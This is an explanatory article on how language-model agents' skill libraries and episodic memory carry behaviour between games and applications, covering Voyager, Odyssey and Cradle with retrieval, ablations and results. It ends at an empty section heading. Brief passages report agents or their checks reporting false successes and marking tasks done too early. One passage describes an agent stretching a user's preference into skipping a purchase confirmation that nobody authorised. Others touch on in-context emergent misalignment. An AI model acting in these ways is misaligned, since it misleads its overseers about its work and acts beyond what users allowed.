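# Skill libraries and episodic memory as carriers of behaviour between games and applications

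## What do agents store, and how can a store carry behaviour from one environment to another?

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model choose each action, carries out that action in other software, and returns the result to the model before the next choice. The language model is called the agent's backbone model, and each game, application or website in which the agent acts is an environment. Some agents are used in only one environment, such as Voyager (2023), which plays Minecraft. Others are used in several. In *CRADLE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran one agent design on four commercial video games and five everyday applications, with the screen as its input and the keyboard and mouse as its output.

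*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning that nothing persists from one call to the next. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and these normally stay fixed during use. To benefit from experience, an agent therefore has to save it elsewhere, usually as text, code and images in files or a database. Before each decision, the agent's program selects some of this material and places it in the prompt, the model's input. This changes the agent's behaviour without changing the model.

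A stored memory can greatly improve a model's performance without any change to its weights. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a hundred rounds of the Game of 24, in which the solver combines four given numbers into an expression equal to 24. The model solved about 10% with a plain prompt. When it also had a text memory that it could rewrite as it went along, its success rate reached 99%. Early in the sequence it wrote a short Python program that searches for a solution by brute force, saved it in the memory and reused it on later puzzles. A control run with much the same instructions but an empty memory got 19%, so most of the gain came from the stored material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went only from 12% to 14% in the same set-up, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never found a general method worth storing. Both models are now old, but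 the mechanism needs little more than a model that uses its prompt.

When something that an agent stored in one environment affects what it does in another, for better or worse, the effect is carry-over.

### What goes into the store

A skill is a stored procedure that the agent can call or follow again. It may be code, as in Voyager, or written instructions. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) gives an example of written instructions for a stock-trading tool: get the current time, use it to update the market status, place the order if the market is open, cancel it if the user asks, and report the account details. A line above the steps describes when to use them. An agent's collection of skills is its skill library, or procedural memory.

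Episodic memory is the record of what happened: screenshots, actions, outcomes, and summaries of these. A reflection is a judgement that the agent writes about why something worked or failed, and keeps for later. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* quotes one from an earlier system, Reflexion: "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". This note is useful for the next attempt at the same task, but it could mislead the agent in a different environment because it is true of one kitchen and does not identify which one.

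The vocabulary comes from psychology. *SoK* (2026) models agent skills on ACT-R, a theory of human cognition in which procedural memory pairs each condition with an action to perform when that condition holds. A Python function that presses some keys may contain only the action, with the condition, if it is recorded at all, in a description next to the code. *SoK* argues that skills are valuable mainly for their reliability, because a procedure that has worked in several contexts is better than a plan improvised on the spot. That seems right, but a skill from a single game has worked in only one context.

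### How the agent finds a stored item

A library of any size will not fit into a prompt, so the agent needs a way of choosing. Choosing which stored items to show the model is called retrieval, and it usually works through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a vector, an arrow from the origin, and the standard measure of likeness between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them:

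cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions in the two lists and adding the results. The denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths, so the value depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In an invented example, an agent has played a farming game in which harmless pop-up messages keep covering the field. Each has a single button, and pressing Enter clears it. The agent stored a skill, "dismiss the pop-up that blocks the view". Now it works in a mail program, where a box has appeared to confirm sending a message without its attachment, and the highlighted button is Send. The agent's current task is "close the box that covers the screen". Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with the task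 at (4, 3), the game skill at (3, 4), and a skill from the mail program itself, "attach a file", at (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, so the game skill ranks far higher, scoring (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96 against (4×4 − 3×3) / 25 = 0.28 for the mail skill. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. If the skill's description names the game, the name will shift the score a little but will not rule the skill out.

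In practice, the agent retrieves the k highest-scoring items. Suzgun and colleagues used the three most similar past problems. *Remember Me, Refine Me* compares the new task with each entry's "when to use" line.

### Five steps from one environment to the next

A store carries behaviour from one environment to another in five steps: the agent acts, writes, stores, retrieves, and acts again. The agent can lose information about the original environment at any step.

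An agent's record of a situation is already incomplete when the agent acts. A screenshot of the farming game does not show that the programmers never gave a notice a second button, or that the game saves itself every minute. Some of what the screen does show is lost before the agent writes anything down. The agent in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) discards its ten oldest screenshots whenever it has accumulated twenty.

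Writing compresses much more. The backbone model turns a long run of screens and key presses into a function or a sentence, and leaves out what looks incidental. The name of the game is an obvious candidate for omission because it was the same whether an attempt worked or failed. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that captions can discard important visual details (here, the single button), and warn that a procedure which succeeded for the wrong reason may become a reusable skill. The model also often has no known answer to check its solution against. In the system that Suzgun and colleagues built, it has to judge for itself whether its solution was correct before saving it.

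Storing sounds like mere filing, but many systems merge, shorten and re-index their entries as the store grows. A note that did say "in the farming game" can lose those words when the system combines it with two other notes about pop-ups. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, who surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory, describe a well-kept entry as having eight fields. One is the content. The others cover:

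- who authorised it, and where it may apply
- whether and how it may change
- where it came from, and when
- which later decisions relied on it
- whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment

Most memory systems, they find, represent only the content explicitly.

Retrieval then ranks the stored items. A rule that takes the top three returns three items even if none suits the task, unless the designer has set a minimum score. Any label of origin still attached to an item is lost at this stage if the program copies only the procedure into the prompt. Han and colleagues consider similarity alone insufficient and would have the agent check an item's recency, compatibility and source before the model sees it. Such checks seem rare. Ding and colleagues counted 435 works, of which 269 deal with retrieval and 87 with validation, the step that should test an entry before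 the agent relies on it.

An agent's next action depends on how closely its model follows what is in its prompt. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this on three agents: one that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path, and one that classifies network attacks. The more a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following, and it helps when the stored record is good but hurts when it is bad. Agents that saved every run scored lower than agents with a small fixed store of examples on the hospital questions (13.0% against 16.9%) and driving (32.5% against 40.5%), and about the same on network attacks. When the researchers stored only runs that matched the known correct answer, scores rose to 38.9% on the hospital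 questions, 50.9% on driving, and 63.3% on network attacks, up from about 60%.

None of these three agents changed environment, so the figures are evidence about copying but not direct evidence about carry-over. They suggest that an agent will use a skill that looks relevant. They also show how the process can form a loop, because the new run can be stored too. If the agent presses Enter in the mail program, the box disappears, and the store can then record that the pop-up rule worked outside the game.

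### Stores compared with weights

Learning can also be stored in a model's weights, either through fine-tuning (further training on examples from the new setting) or by training one model on many games from the start. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, reports a single model trained on over 500 billion tokens (word fragments and similar units that such models process), including more than 20,000 hours of game play. The model then plays games it has not seen. Whatever its training on one game contributes to its play in another is spread across its parameters, not stored in an entry that someone could read.

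A person can read a skill library, correct a line in it, delete an entry, or copy the whole library to another agent. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls such libraries portable, human-readable and versionable, and notes that different agents and models can share them. By contrast, according to *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026), procedures that fine-tuning has put into the weights are neither inspectable nor modular. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) observes that changing the memory around a frozen model is cheaper than retraining the model, and that retraining risks catastrophic forgetting, where new learning damages old abilities. However, the frozen model's own abilities limit how much a store can help, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two-point gain on the Game of 24 illustrates.

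These advantages have limits. Deleting an entry does not delete the summaries and embeddings derived from it, and Ding and colleagues found few systems that delete those too. Copying a library to a second agent also copies its mistakes. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* rates writing new procedures as significantly riskier than recording facts or events, because a procedure can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

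### Why one screen and keyboard matters

Older game agents mostly acted through an application programming interface (API), a set of named functions specific to one program. A skill for such an agent might call a function that mines a block in Minecraft. In a mail program, that skill would stop with an error because the function does not exist there. The error is a crude, unintended safeguard against running the code in the wrong place.

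Agents that use the screen have given this up for generality. *Game-TARS* has three core actions: moving the mouse, clicking a mouse button and pressing keys. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game-playing agents, translates the output of different agents into the same short list of mouse and keyboard events. Every program on a computer accepts these events. For example, an agent can press Enter or click a given point on the screen in both the farming game and the mail program.

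The existing checks cover the form of an action. *GTAGym* (2026), a test environment built on a commercial game, rejects an action if it contains an unknown field, a duplicate key, an invalid duration or a mouse movement outside the permitted range. It does not check whether the action makes sense at that moment. In its shooting tasks, where only the mouse counts, the software ignores a well-formed key press, so the agent gets no error message to learn from.

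Screen control no longer seems weaker than APIs, so there is less reason to avoid the problem by going back to them. Aggarwal and Welleck tested one agent, with the same system prompt and the same mouse and keyboard actions, on four programs they had built for competitions in navigation and image segmentation. It placed first, second, third and sixth. When they replaced screen control with direct text commands, scores changed by at most four points, and screen control scored higher in two of the four competitions.

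A different API would stop only stored code from carrying over to a new environment. A reflection such as "pop-ups never matter, clear them at once" calls no function. The model reads it as text and can act on it through whatever interface it has.

### Techniques and norms

That reflection contains both a technique, which tells the agent how to do something ("Press Enter to clear a pop-up"), and a norm, which is a view of what is worth doing or what is allowed ("Pop-ups never matter"). Games have many norms that make sense only inside them. In many role-playing games, for example, it is good play to search every house for valuables or to reload after a reckless gamble. An agent could store either as a lesson without marking it as specific to the game.

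Stored norms can also grow beyond their original meaning within ordinary software. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a user's preference for fast checkout builds up over many interactions until the agent treats it as permission to skip the confirmation on a purchase, though nobody granted that permission.

Researchers have begun to study directly how far text in a prompt can shift a model's general conduct, under the name in-context emergent misalignment. They put examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour into the prompt, without changing the weights, and look at how the model answers unrelated, harmless questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Afonin and colleagues that the effect is stronger when instructions tell the model to prioritise its context. Agents with a memory often have similar instructions to use what they retrieve. The comparison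 is limited, though, because those studies use examples of bad behaviour and most of a game log is innocuous.

An experiment that measures task success will often detect a technique that does not fit its new environment, because the task fails. It may miss a misplaced norm, which can leave the success rate unchanged or even raise it. For example, an agent that dismisses every warning without reading it still completes its tasks, possibly faster.

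## How does Voyager write, store and reuse a skill?

In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other machines, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace the skill library in language-model agents back to Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues presented in *Voyager* (2023). Minecraft players collect blocks and turn them into tools, and better tools let them collect rarer materials, from wood to stone, iron and then diamond. Voyager receives the state of the game as text, without seeing the screen, and acts by running JavaScript programs through Mineflayer, an API that controls a Minecraft character.

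### From a task to a stored program

Voyager writes each skill to complete a task. One skill printed in the paper, for example, smelts five pieces of raw iron in a furnace. To get a task, Voyager prompts GPT-4 to propose one that is new but not too hard. The prompt lists the character's inventory, surroundings, health and position, and the tasks it has completed or failed. It also rules out building, planting and trading, because Voyager would have trouble confirming success from the character's status alone.

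Voyager uses a second prompt to get a JavaScript function for the task from GPT-4. This prompt includes basic functions for actions such as mining, crafting and smelting, some relevant skills from the library, and general advice on the task from GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. Voyager runs the new function in the game and collects errors from the JavaScript interpreter and progress messages from the game, for example that the character needs two more planks to make a stick. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, got an error because Minecraft has no such item, and rewrote the program to make a wooden axe.

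Another instance of GPT-4 then judges from the task and the current state of the game whether the task is done, and gives advice if it is not. The advice, messages and errors go into the next prompt for code. Voyager allows up to four rounds. If the judge accepts the result, Voyager adds the program to the skill library and the task to the list of completed tasks. Otherwise it adds the task to the list of failures and may return to it later. A program therefore needs only one success to enter the library, in one place and with one inventory.

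### What an entry contains

Each entry in Voyager's skill library stores a program as its value. Its key is the embedding of a short description, which GPT-3.5 writes from the code in at most six sentences. To find skills for a new task, Voyager asks GPT-3.5 how to do the task, adds the latest feedback from the game to the answer, embeds the combined text, and retrieves the five entries with the nearest keys. GPT-4 receives the code of these five programs and can call, adapt or ignore them.

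Wang and colleagues checked 309 retrievals. The right skill ranked first in 80.2% of them and among the top five in 96.5%. Every entry was about Minecraft, so these figures are a poor guide to a library that mixes several environments.

Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write each skill as a "generic and reusable" function, because later programs will build on it. The function should check the inventory for each item it needs and collect whatever is missing.

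But an entry has no separate field for when the skill applies. A condition is recorded only if GPT-4 wrote a check into the code or GPT-3.5 happened to mention it in the description. The printed examples are uneven in this respect:

- The fishing skill checks for a fishing rod, makes one if there is none, and tries again if something interrupts a cast.
- The smelting skill makes a furnace if the character has none, but takes the raw iron and the coal for granted.
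- A skill for mining deepslate, a hard rock found far underground, equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the character has one.

A skill for making planks has a subtler fault, which appears only when the character starts without a log. The program checks the inventory for a log and records its wood type so that it can make matching planks. If there is no log, it mines one but does not check the inventory again. The wood type is still blank, so the program tries to craft an item with no name. The skill could have passed the judge in any run where the character already had a log.

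Even code without a bug can depend on an unstated condition. The skill for filling a bucket with water makes the character walk up to water, look at it and use the bucket. An agent asked to collect a bucket of lava would probably retrieve this program, and most of the steps would be right. But a Minecraft character can fall into water without harm, whereas lava usually kills it. The entry doesn't record that walking up to the liquid is safe only because it is water.

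### Skills that call other skills

To get a rod, the fishing skill calls another function, `craftFishingRod`, rather than including the steps itself. The smelting skill calls one that makes a furnace, and the planks skill calls one that mines a log. Building new skills from stored ones is called composition, and it lets a short program carry out a long series of actions.

Wang and colleagues tested Voyager's parts by removing them one at a time. They measured effort in iterations, or rounds of prompting for code. The full agent found 63 different items in 160 iterations. Without the library, its progress tended to level off in the later stages, as one would expect if the benefit comes from building on earlier skills. The number of iterations needed to reach each grade of tool fits this too. Wooden tools took 6 iterations with the library and 7 without it, stone tools took 11 with and 9 without,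 and iron tools took 21 with and 29 without. Only the agent with the library made a diamond tool, and it did so in just one of three runs.

Other parts of the design also had large effects. Replacing the task proposals with a random order cut the number of items the agent found by 93%, and removing the judge cut it by 73%. The judge also determines when the agent moves on from a task, so the 73% drop does not isolate the effect of bad skills. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

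A newer model can do worse in the same loop. For *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and changed the prompts only where necessary. The agent then needed 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 in the original. They suggest the old prompts may be partly responsible.

### The test in a new world

To test reuse, Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, put it in a newly generated world and set four tasks the agent had not done before. They ran Voyager with and without the library it had built earlier. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that divides a goal into subgoals and has no skill library or judge of its own. GPT-4 produced the subgoals for both agents. Each method had three attempts at each task, with at most 50 iterations per attempt.

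The table gives the average number of iterations, followed by the number of successful attempts.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |
| Voyager without the library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | – (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
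| AutoGPT without the library | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |

The skill library mainly saved Voyager time. The agent succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, but its average across the four tasks was 19 iterations with the library and about 30 without. These numbers are rough because each task had only three attempts. For the lava bucket, the agent averaged 21 iterations with the library (with a spread of 5) and 27 without it (with a spread of 9), so that difference could easily be chance.

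With Voyager's library, AutoGPT went from no successes to 4 out of 12, so the library was of some use to an agent that had not written it. MineDojo's public *Voyager* repository includes learned libraries that anyone can load for a new task. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from robotics. It tested models that write control programs for simulated robots and save what works. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library and 60.6% with one that another model had built. With a library it had built itself, it succeeded 42.4% of the time, so an agent's own library isn't certain to help it.

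The new-world test gave Voyager different terrain and an empty inventory but kept the recipes, block names and programming interface the same, so it changed much less than its name suggests. A function that crafts a furnace in one Minecraft world will craft one in any other, given the materials.

The new tasks also closely resembled old ones. In one of its exploration runs, the agent had already made a diamond sword and a clock. A golden sword has the same recipe as a diamond sword but with gold instead of diamond, and a compass has the same recipe as a clock but with iron instead of gold. This is therefore good evidence of reuse within one environment, but not of carry-over to another game or a desktop application, which later studies test more directly.

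### How a wrong verdict spreads

Voyager stores whatever the judge accepts, so a wrong verdict can put a faulty program in the library. The judge is given the game's state only after the program has run. In one worked example in its prompt, the task is to kill a zombie, and the correct verdict is success because the character has rotten flesh, which zombies drop. By that reasoning, a character that was already carrying rotten flesh would pass without killing anything. Another example treats a full hunger bar as proof that the character has eaten.

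The judge may also miss a program's harmful side effects. In Voyager's version of the game, a character that dies comes back with its inventory intact, so a program that gets the character killed on the way to coal could still pass.

Wang and colleagues list the opposite error among Voyager's limitations. The judge sometimes did not recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. This kind of error keeps a good skill out of the library without adding a faulty one.

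Smyth and Suglia measured the more worrying error, in which the judge accepts a failure as a success. They extended Voyager with screenshots, set it 50 building tasks and checked the judge's verdicts by hand. Of the 20 successes the judge reported, 18 were real. Both mistakes were among the four pyramids it had judged successful. This is a small sample from one model, but Li and colleagues find that such judges tend to accept failures as successes in studies that report the direction of the errors.

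In an extreme case from the *SEAR* benchmark, an agent had to build its own check for whether a robot had placed an object correctly, and it calibrated the check on sixteen episodes. The check reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. Each verdict ended the attempt, and the agent saved the verdict in memory as a fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

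Any program that calls a faulty skill, such as the planks skill, inherits its bug. If the new program crashes, GPT-4 receives the error and has a few rounds to work around it, so an obvious fault may only cause a delay. A fault that raises no error is harder to catch. Suppose the library contains a zombie-killing skill that does nothing but was accepted because of some old rotten flesh. A later program might call it to make an area safe before digging for iron. If no zombie is around, the program finds the iron and passes, and the library then has two entries that don't match their descriptions. The list of completed tasks, which GPT-4 uses to propose the next task, is also wrong. Voyager's published pseudocode has a step for adding a skill but none for revising or removing one.

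Some later systems require more than a single success. RoboBridge, a robot system described by Li and colleagues, replaces a stored procedure only if the new version does better in held-out test runs. Without that step, its success rate fell from 83% to 69% on one set of tasks and from 94% to 63% on another. Another system, Lifelong Robot Library Learning, reruns old tasks after reorganising its shared code and restores the earlier solution for any task that now fails.

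Such tests catch only the problems their cases cover. In DynaHarness, a third system from the survey, a revision extended a routine for putting things in a microwave to every kind of fixture. The revision passed its check, but in the next full evaluation, tasks that involved placing an object on a stove had 79 fewer successes. The system recovered them only when the revision was undone.

### What Odyssey took from Voyager

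In *Odyssey*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built a larger Minecraft skill library on top of Voyager's. They reused 18 of Voyager's basic operations, such as mining a block or crafting an item, which they call primitive skills. They added 22 primitives of their own and combined these skills into 183 larger ones. Odyssey therefore seems to have inherited mostly the base that Voyager's designers supplied, not the programs GPT-4 wrote during play.

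The larger skills call other skills when a prerequisite is missing. If the character has no iron pickaxe, the skill for mining diamonds first runs the skill for making one, which checks for its own materials. Mining a diamond involves 13 nested skills. With Odyssey's library, the character obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 runs, and within fifteen minutes in all of them. If each skill worked 95% of the time, independently and without retries, the whole chain would succeed only about half the time (0.95^13 ≈ 0.51). This suggests that combining skills need not multiply errors if the skills are reliable and check for what they need.

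Odyssey also gives its judge the inventory from both before and after the task, which would show that the agent already had the rotten flesh. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same structure could work in other games, on websites and in robotics if someone redefined the basic actions, for example as key presses and mouse movements. Their experiments all took place in Minecraft.

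## How does Cradle keep skills and experience across games and desktop software?

Unlike Voyager, Cradle works through the screen, keyboard and mouse, so it can in principle use any program. Tan and colleagues call this General Computer Control. An early version of the paper, *Towards General Computer Control* (2024), covered a single game. The full version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, covered four games, five applications and OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software.

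In the published experiments, Cradle did not carry skills or experience from one program to another, even though it used the same agent design, backbone model and keyboard control in all of them.

### From the screen to a key press

Cradle has six modules. Five of them do the work of each round, and the sixth, memory, holds what the others need. In Red Dead Redemption 2, a game about outlaws in the American West, a round goes like this:

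1. In information gathering, Cradle takes a video of the last action at two frames per second. GPT-4o, the backbone model, transcribes the text in the key frames and describes the last frame. Other image tools mark objects and icons that GPT-4o tends to miss.
2. In self-reflection, GPT-4o compares up to eight frames and judges whether the action worked and, if not, why.
3. In task inference, GPT-4o decides what to do now. After three rounds on a new task, Cradle goes back to the last long task it had set aside.
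4. In skill curation, GPT-4o writes code for any control that the game has just explained, and Cradle retrieves stored skills that resemble the task.
5. In action planning, GPT-4o chooses a skill and sets its parameters, such as how far to turn. A program then converts the skill into key presses and mouse movements.

In one mission, the agent needed a gun but picked a knife. Because the game kept prompting it to reopen the weapon menu, GPT-4o concluded that the knife was the wrong choice, and the agent picked the gun in a later round.

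Up to a minute could pass between two actions, so Cradle pressed Escape to pause the game while GPT-4o ran. The pause animation lasted up to half a second, during which wolves kept moving and the agent could not respond.

Cradle also gets much less informative feedback than Voyager, which receives an error message when a program fails. To open a cabinet in Red Dead Redemption 2, for example, a player has to hold down the R key for long enough. If the key is released too soon, nothing happens, and GPT-4o has trouble distinguishing this from choosing the wrong action, so its reflection on the failure is partly a guess.

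### What a stored skill contains

Cradle's procedural memory is a library of Python functions. The prompt for Red Dead Redemption 2 includes examples of how to write them. If the on-screen instruction is "press X to play the card", GPT-4o should write a function called `play_card`, with a comment that repeats the instruction and a line that presses X for two seconds. The prompt limits the function's name to words from the instruction, so the stored skill won't mention the game or the situation unless the instruction does.

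Cradle retrieves skills much as Voyager does, using the same OpenAI embedding model, but it embeds each skill's code and comments as well as its description. Tan and colleagues observe that retrieval depends directly on the quality of the comments GPT-4o wrote.

The application prompts then use similarity a second time. For example, the Chrome prompt includes instructions for GPT-4o to identify the available skill closest in meaning to the current subtask and, if there is one, select it.

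Before storing a new function, Cradle checks that:

- the code is valid
- the documentation has the right format
- no stored skill already has the same name

These checks test only a skill's form, so a Cradle skill, unlike a Voyager program, can enter the library without ever having run. This is a weakness because GPT-4o often misread the game's pictures of keys and mouse buttons, and a function that presses the wrong key would pass all three checks. Cradle can rewrite the function later, but only if GPT-4o detects the mistake.

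None of the checks tests where a skill applies. This can matter even within one game, since the E key in Red Dead Redemption 2 does different things in different situations.

The check for duplicate names could also cause a problem in a library shared by several games. Suppose two games display instructions to open the map with different keys. GPT-4o would probably name both functions `open_map`, and Cradle would not store the second. The agent playing the second game would then have only the function with the first game's key.

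### Five interactions and a running summary

Cradle's episodic memory has short-term and long-term parts. The short-term part holds the last five interactions, including the screenshots, their descriptions, the actions and GPT-4o's reasons for them. Tan and colleagues found that recent information was crucial for decisions, but that a much longer record led GPT-4o to hallucinate. With too many old screenshots in the prompt, it could confuse past frames with the current one.

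The long-term part is a text summary. GPT-4o rewrites it using the existing summary and the latest screenshots and descriptions. Tan and colleagues compare this to a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward only a fixed-size record of what came before. The prompt stays short however long the game lasts, but if GPT-4o leaves a detail out of one summary, and the detail is more than five interactions old, later summaries cannot recover it.

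The summary helps when the current screen doesn't show something the agent needs to know. In Stardew Valley, a farming game, the agent had to plant a parsnip seed, water it for four days and harvest the crop. GPT-4o could not recognise a ripe parsnip, but it could count the days from the summary. In CapCut, a video editor, one task was to cut a clip at the moment a ball enters the goal. GPT-4o found the moment, at eight seconds, and Cradle kept that time in episodic memory until it made the cut.

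A record can also contain an error that the agent can't detect. In the city-building game Cities: Skylines, Cradle stores the coordinates of everything it builds so that it can join the next road to the last one. It sometimes built a road that ended above water. It then stored the point on the water's surface beneath the road, some distance from the road's actual end, and could not extend the road from there.

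How much this memory holds lessons rather than events depends on the prompt. For Red Dead Redemption 2, GPT-4o must describe tasks, characters and behaviour in chronological order and must not make suggestions. For Cities: Skylines and the applications, the summary should draw on the latest self-reflection, so a judgement about why something failed can stay in memory beyond five interactions.

Even then, the judgement seems to last only as long as the task. Tan and colleagues do not describe Cradle searching its records of earlier runs or of other programs. In the prompts for Cities: Skylines, Outlook and Feishu (an office application), they even tell GPT-4o to assume that it is doing the task from scratch. Cradle's episodic memory is therefore more like notes for a single task than a store of experience, and the skill library is the only part of Cradle that clearly could carry behaviour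 from one environment to another.

### Where the skills came from

How much Cradle learned for itself varied a great deal between environments.

| Environment | Main source of skills | What the developers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Instructions on the screen during play | Basic movement, aiming and selection, and some longer skills |
| Stardew Valley | The game's manual | Longer skills for doors, shopping and going to bed |
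| Cities: Skylines | Exploration of the toolbar | A template for skills and a plan for the city |
| Dealer's Life 2 | The developers | All skills |
| Five applications | The developers | General mouse and keyboard skills, with extra ones for particular applications |
| OSWorld | The developers | One fixed list for all 369 tasks |

Cradle learns most like a new player in Red Dead Redemption 2. The first chapter introduces controls one at a time, and GPT-4o turned each instruction into a function. Tan and colleagues supplied basic skills the game doesn't explain clearly, such as turning and walking forward. They also added longer skills to reduce calls to GPT-4o. One of these, `follow`, keeps the character behind another character for a set number of steps, by default 20. Raising this number greatly improved performance on three tasks, two of which consisted of following someone on horseback,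 but it made the agent much worse at a search on a snowy mountain, where it had to keep switching between following and climbing.

In the second chapter, the agent had to travel from its camp to a shop in town and buy supplies, with few instructions on the screen. Because this agent had skipped the tutorials, Tan and colleagues put all the necessary skills into its memory at the start, rather than giving it the library built up in the first chapter. The agent completed the task, but this is not evidence that skills it had learned earlier helped.

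In Stardew Valley, simple skills such as using a tool came mainly from the manual, but GPT-4o could not position the character precisely enough to get through a door. Cradle's developers therefore wrote `go_through_door` and similar skills, some of which find their target by matching part of the screen against a stored picture, which ties them to that game's artwork.

The paper also describes all four Stardew Valley movement skills as pressing the W key, and the skill for moving up as moving the character south. These may just be slips in the paper, but if the skill library contained the same descriptions, a format check would not have caught the errors.

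Cities: Skylines has no detailed tutorial, so Cradle explored the toolbar. It moved the mouse over each button, read the description that popped up, and had GPT-4o fill in a template to make a skill. It then ran the new skill to open the menu behind the button, and did the same for the buttons inside. The Education button was locked until the city had 440 inhabitants, so GPT-4o made no skill for it. The library therefore covers only what was unlocked during exploration, and would be out of date once the city had grown.

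Some of these skills also depend on each other. The skill `try_place_two_lane_road` only shows a preview, and the agent has to call `confirm_placement` to build the road. GPT-4o sometimes went on to the next road without confirming the last one, which left a gap. Each skill worked as described, but the library didn't enforce the confirmation step.

Tan and colleagues wrote all of Cradle's skills for Dealer's Life 2, a game about running a pawn shop, from `give_price` to one that clicks the first option in a dialog. They say they did this because the game has few kinds of screen, with buttons in fixed positions, and because learning by trial could be ruinous. An agent that didn't know what the price box was for might type in $100,000 and lose all its money. This precaution is sensible and would matter more in software that handles real money.

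For the five applications, Tan and colleagues considered skill generation unnecessary because most operations are a single click or key press. They supplied general mouse and keyboard skills and added others for particular applications. In CapCut, for example, `go_to_timestamp` moves to a given second of a video, using a conversion between key presses and time that the developers worked out beforehand for that program.

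Some of Cradle's knowledge of the applications came from its backbone model, GPT-4o, rather than from the developers or its memory. For example, when asked to reopen the last closed page in Chrome, it pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, taking one step where people were expected to need three. A study of carry-over has to allow for this, because the backbone model's training may let an agent do well in a second environment regardless of what it stored in the first.

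### Results and ablations

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested Cradle, running most tasks five times and having people judge the outcome. In Red Dead Redemption 2, the agent completed the first two missions of the main story, which take a new player about 40 minutes. It followed other characters reliably but was weak at anything that needed quick or precise action, succeeding in one of five attempts at a gunfight at night.

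The results in the other games were similarly uneven:

- In Stardew Valley, the agent harvested a parsnip in four runs out of five, but completed a shopping trip in only one.
- In Dealer's Life 2, it made an average profit of 39.6% on what it spent in a week, and 87.4% in its best run. In one sale it passed on a necklace that it knew to be fake.
- In Cities: Skylines, it supplied enough electricity in every run but enough water in only one of five. Its cities reached an average of 450 inhabitants. When a person corrected up to three small mistakes, such as an unconnected pipe, the average rose to 850.

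In the applications, the success rate ranged from 44% in Meitu, a photo editor, to 88% in Chrome, and was about 61% over all 25 tasks. Cradle often clicked in the wrong place and sometimes stopped too early. When downloading a file, for example, GPT-4o tended to mark the task as complete as soon as the Save dialog opened. Cradle's own memory played no part in addressing this. The developers noticed the recurring mistake and added rules to the self-reflection prompt.

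Cradle completed 7.8% of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, compared with 5.0% for GPT-4o alone. It gained about ten tasks, nine of them in GIMP, an image editor. Tan and colleagues attribute much of the gain to self-reflection, which helped the agent recognise tasks that could not be done. Every task used the same fixed list of skills, so the gain can't have come from a growing library.

These scores are a poor guide to what screen-based agents can do now, and the 2026 competition results from Aggarwal and Welleck are a better one. Cradle is relevant here mainly because it is still an unusually detailed account of one memory design used in both games and office software.

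Tan and colleagues also compared Cradle with three simpler versions on five tasks from Red Dead Redemption 2 and the parsnip task. According to their conference slides, the first version had only information gathering, skill curation and action planning. The second added self-reflection and episodic memory. The third, modelled on Voyager, received a written description of the screen instead of the image. All three could follow a character named Dutch along a path, although the Voyager-like version succeeded in only three of five attempts. None of them succeeded on the four hardest tasks, while the full agent succeeded four times out of five on two of these and once out of five on the other two.

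This is better evidence for task inference than for procedural memory, though Tan and colleagues take it as evidence for both. Even the simplest version kept skill curation, and they don't report testing the full agent with only the skill library removed. Voyager's ablation did make that comparison, so it is much more informative about what stored skills contribute.

The results for episodic memory are hard to interpret for another reason. The second version supposedly had episodic memory, yet Tan and colleagues attribute its failure to harvest the parsnip partly to the lack of a summary. The printed prompts have GPT-4o infer the task and write the summary in the same call, so a version without task inference would probably lose both. If so, the ablation can't separate the benefit of remembering earlier days from that of planning the next step.

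### What the environments share

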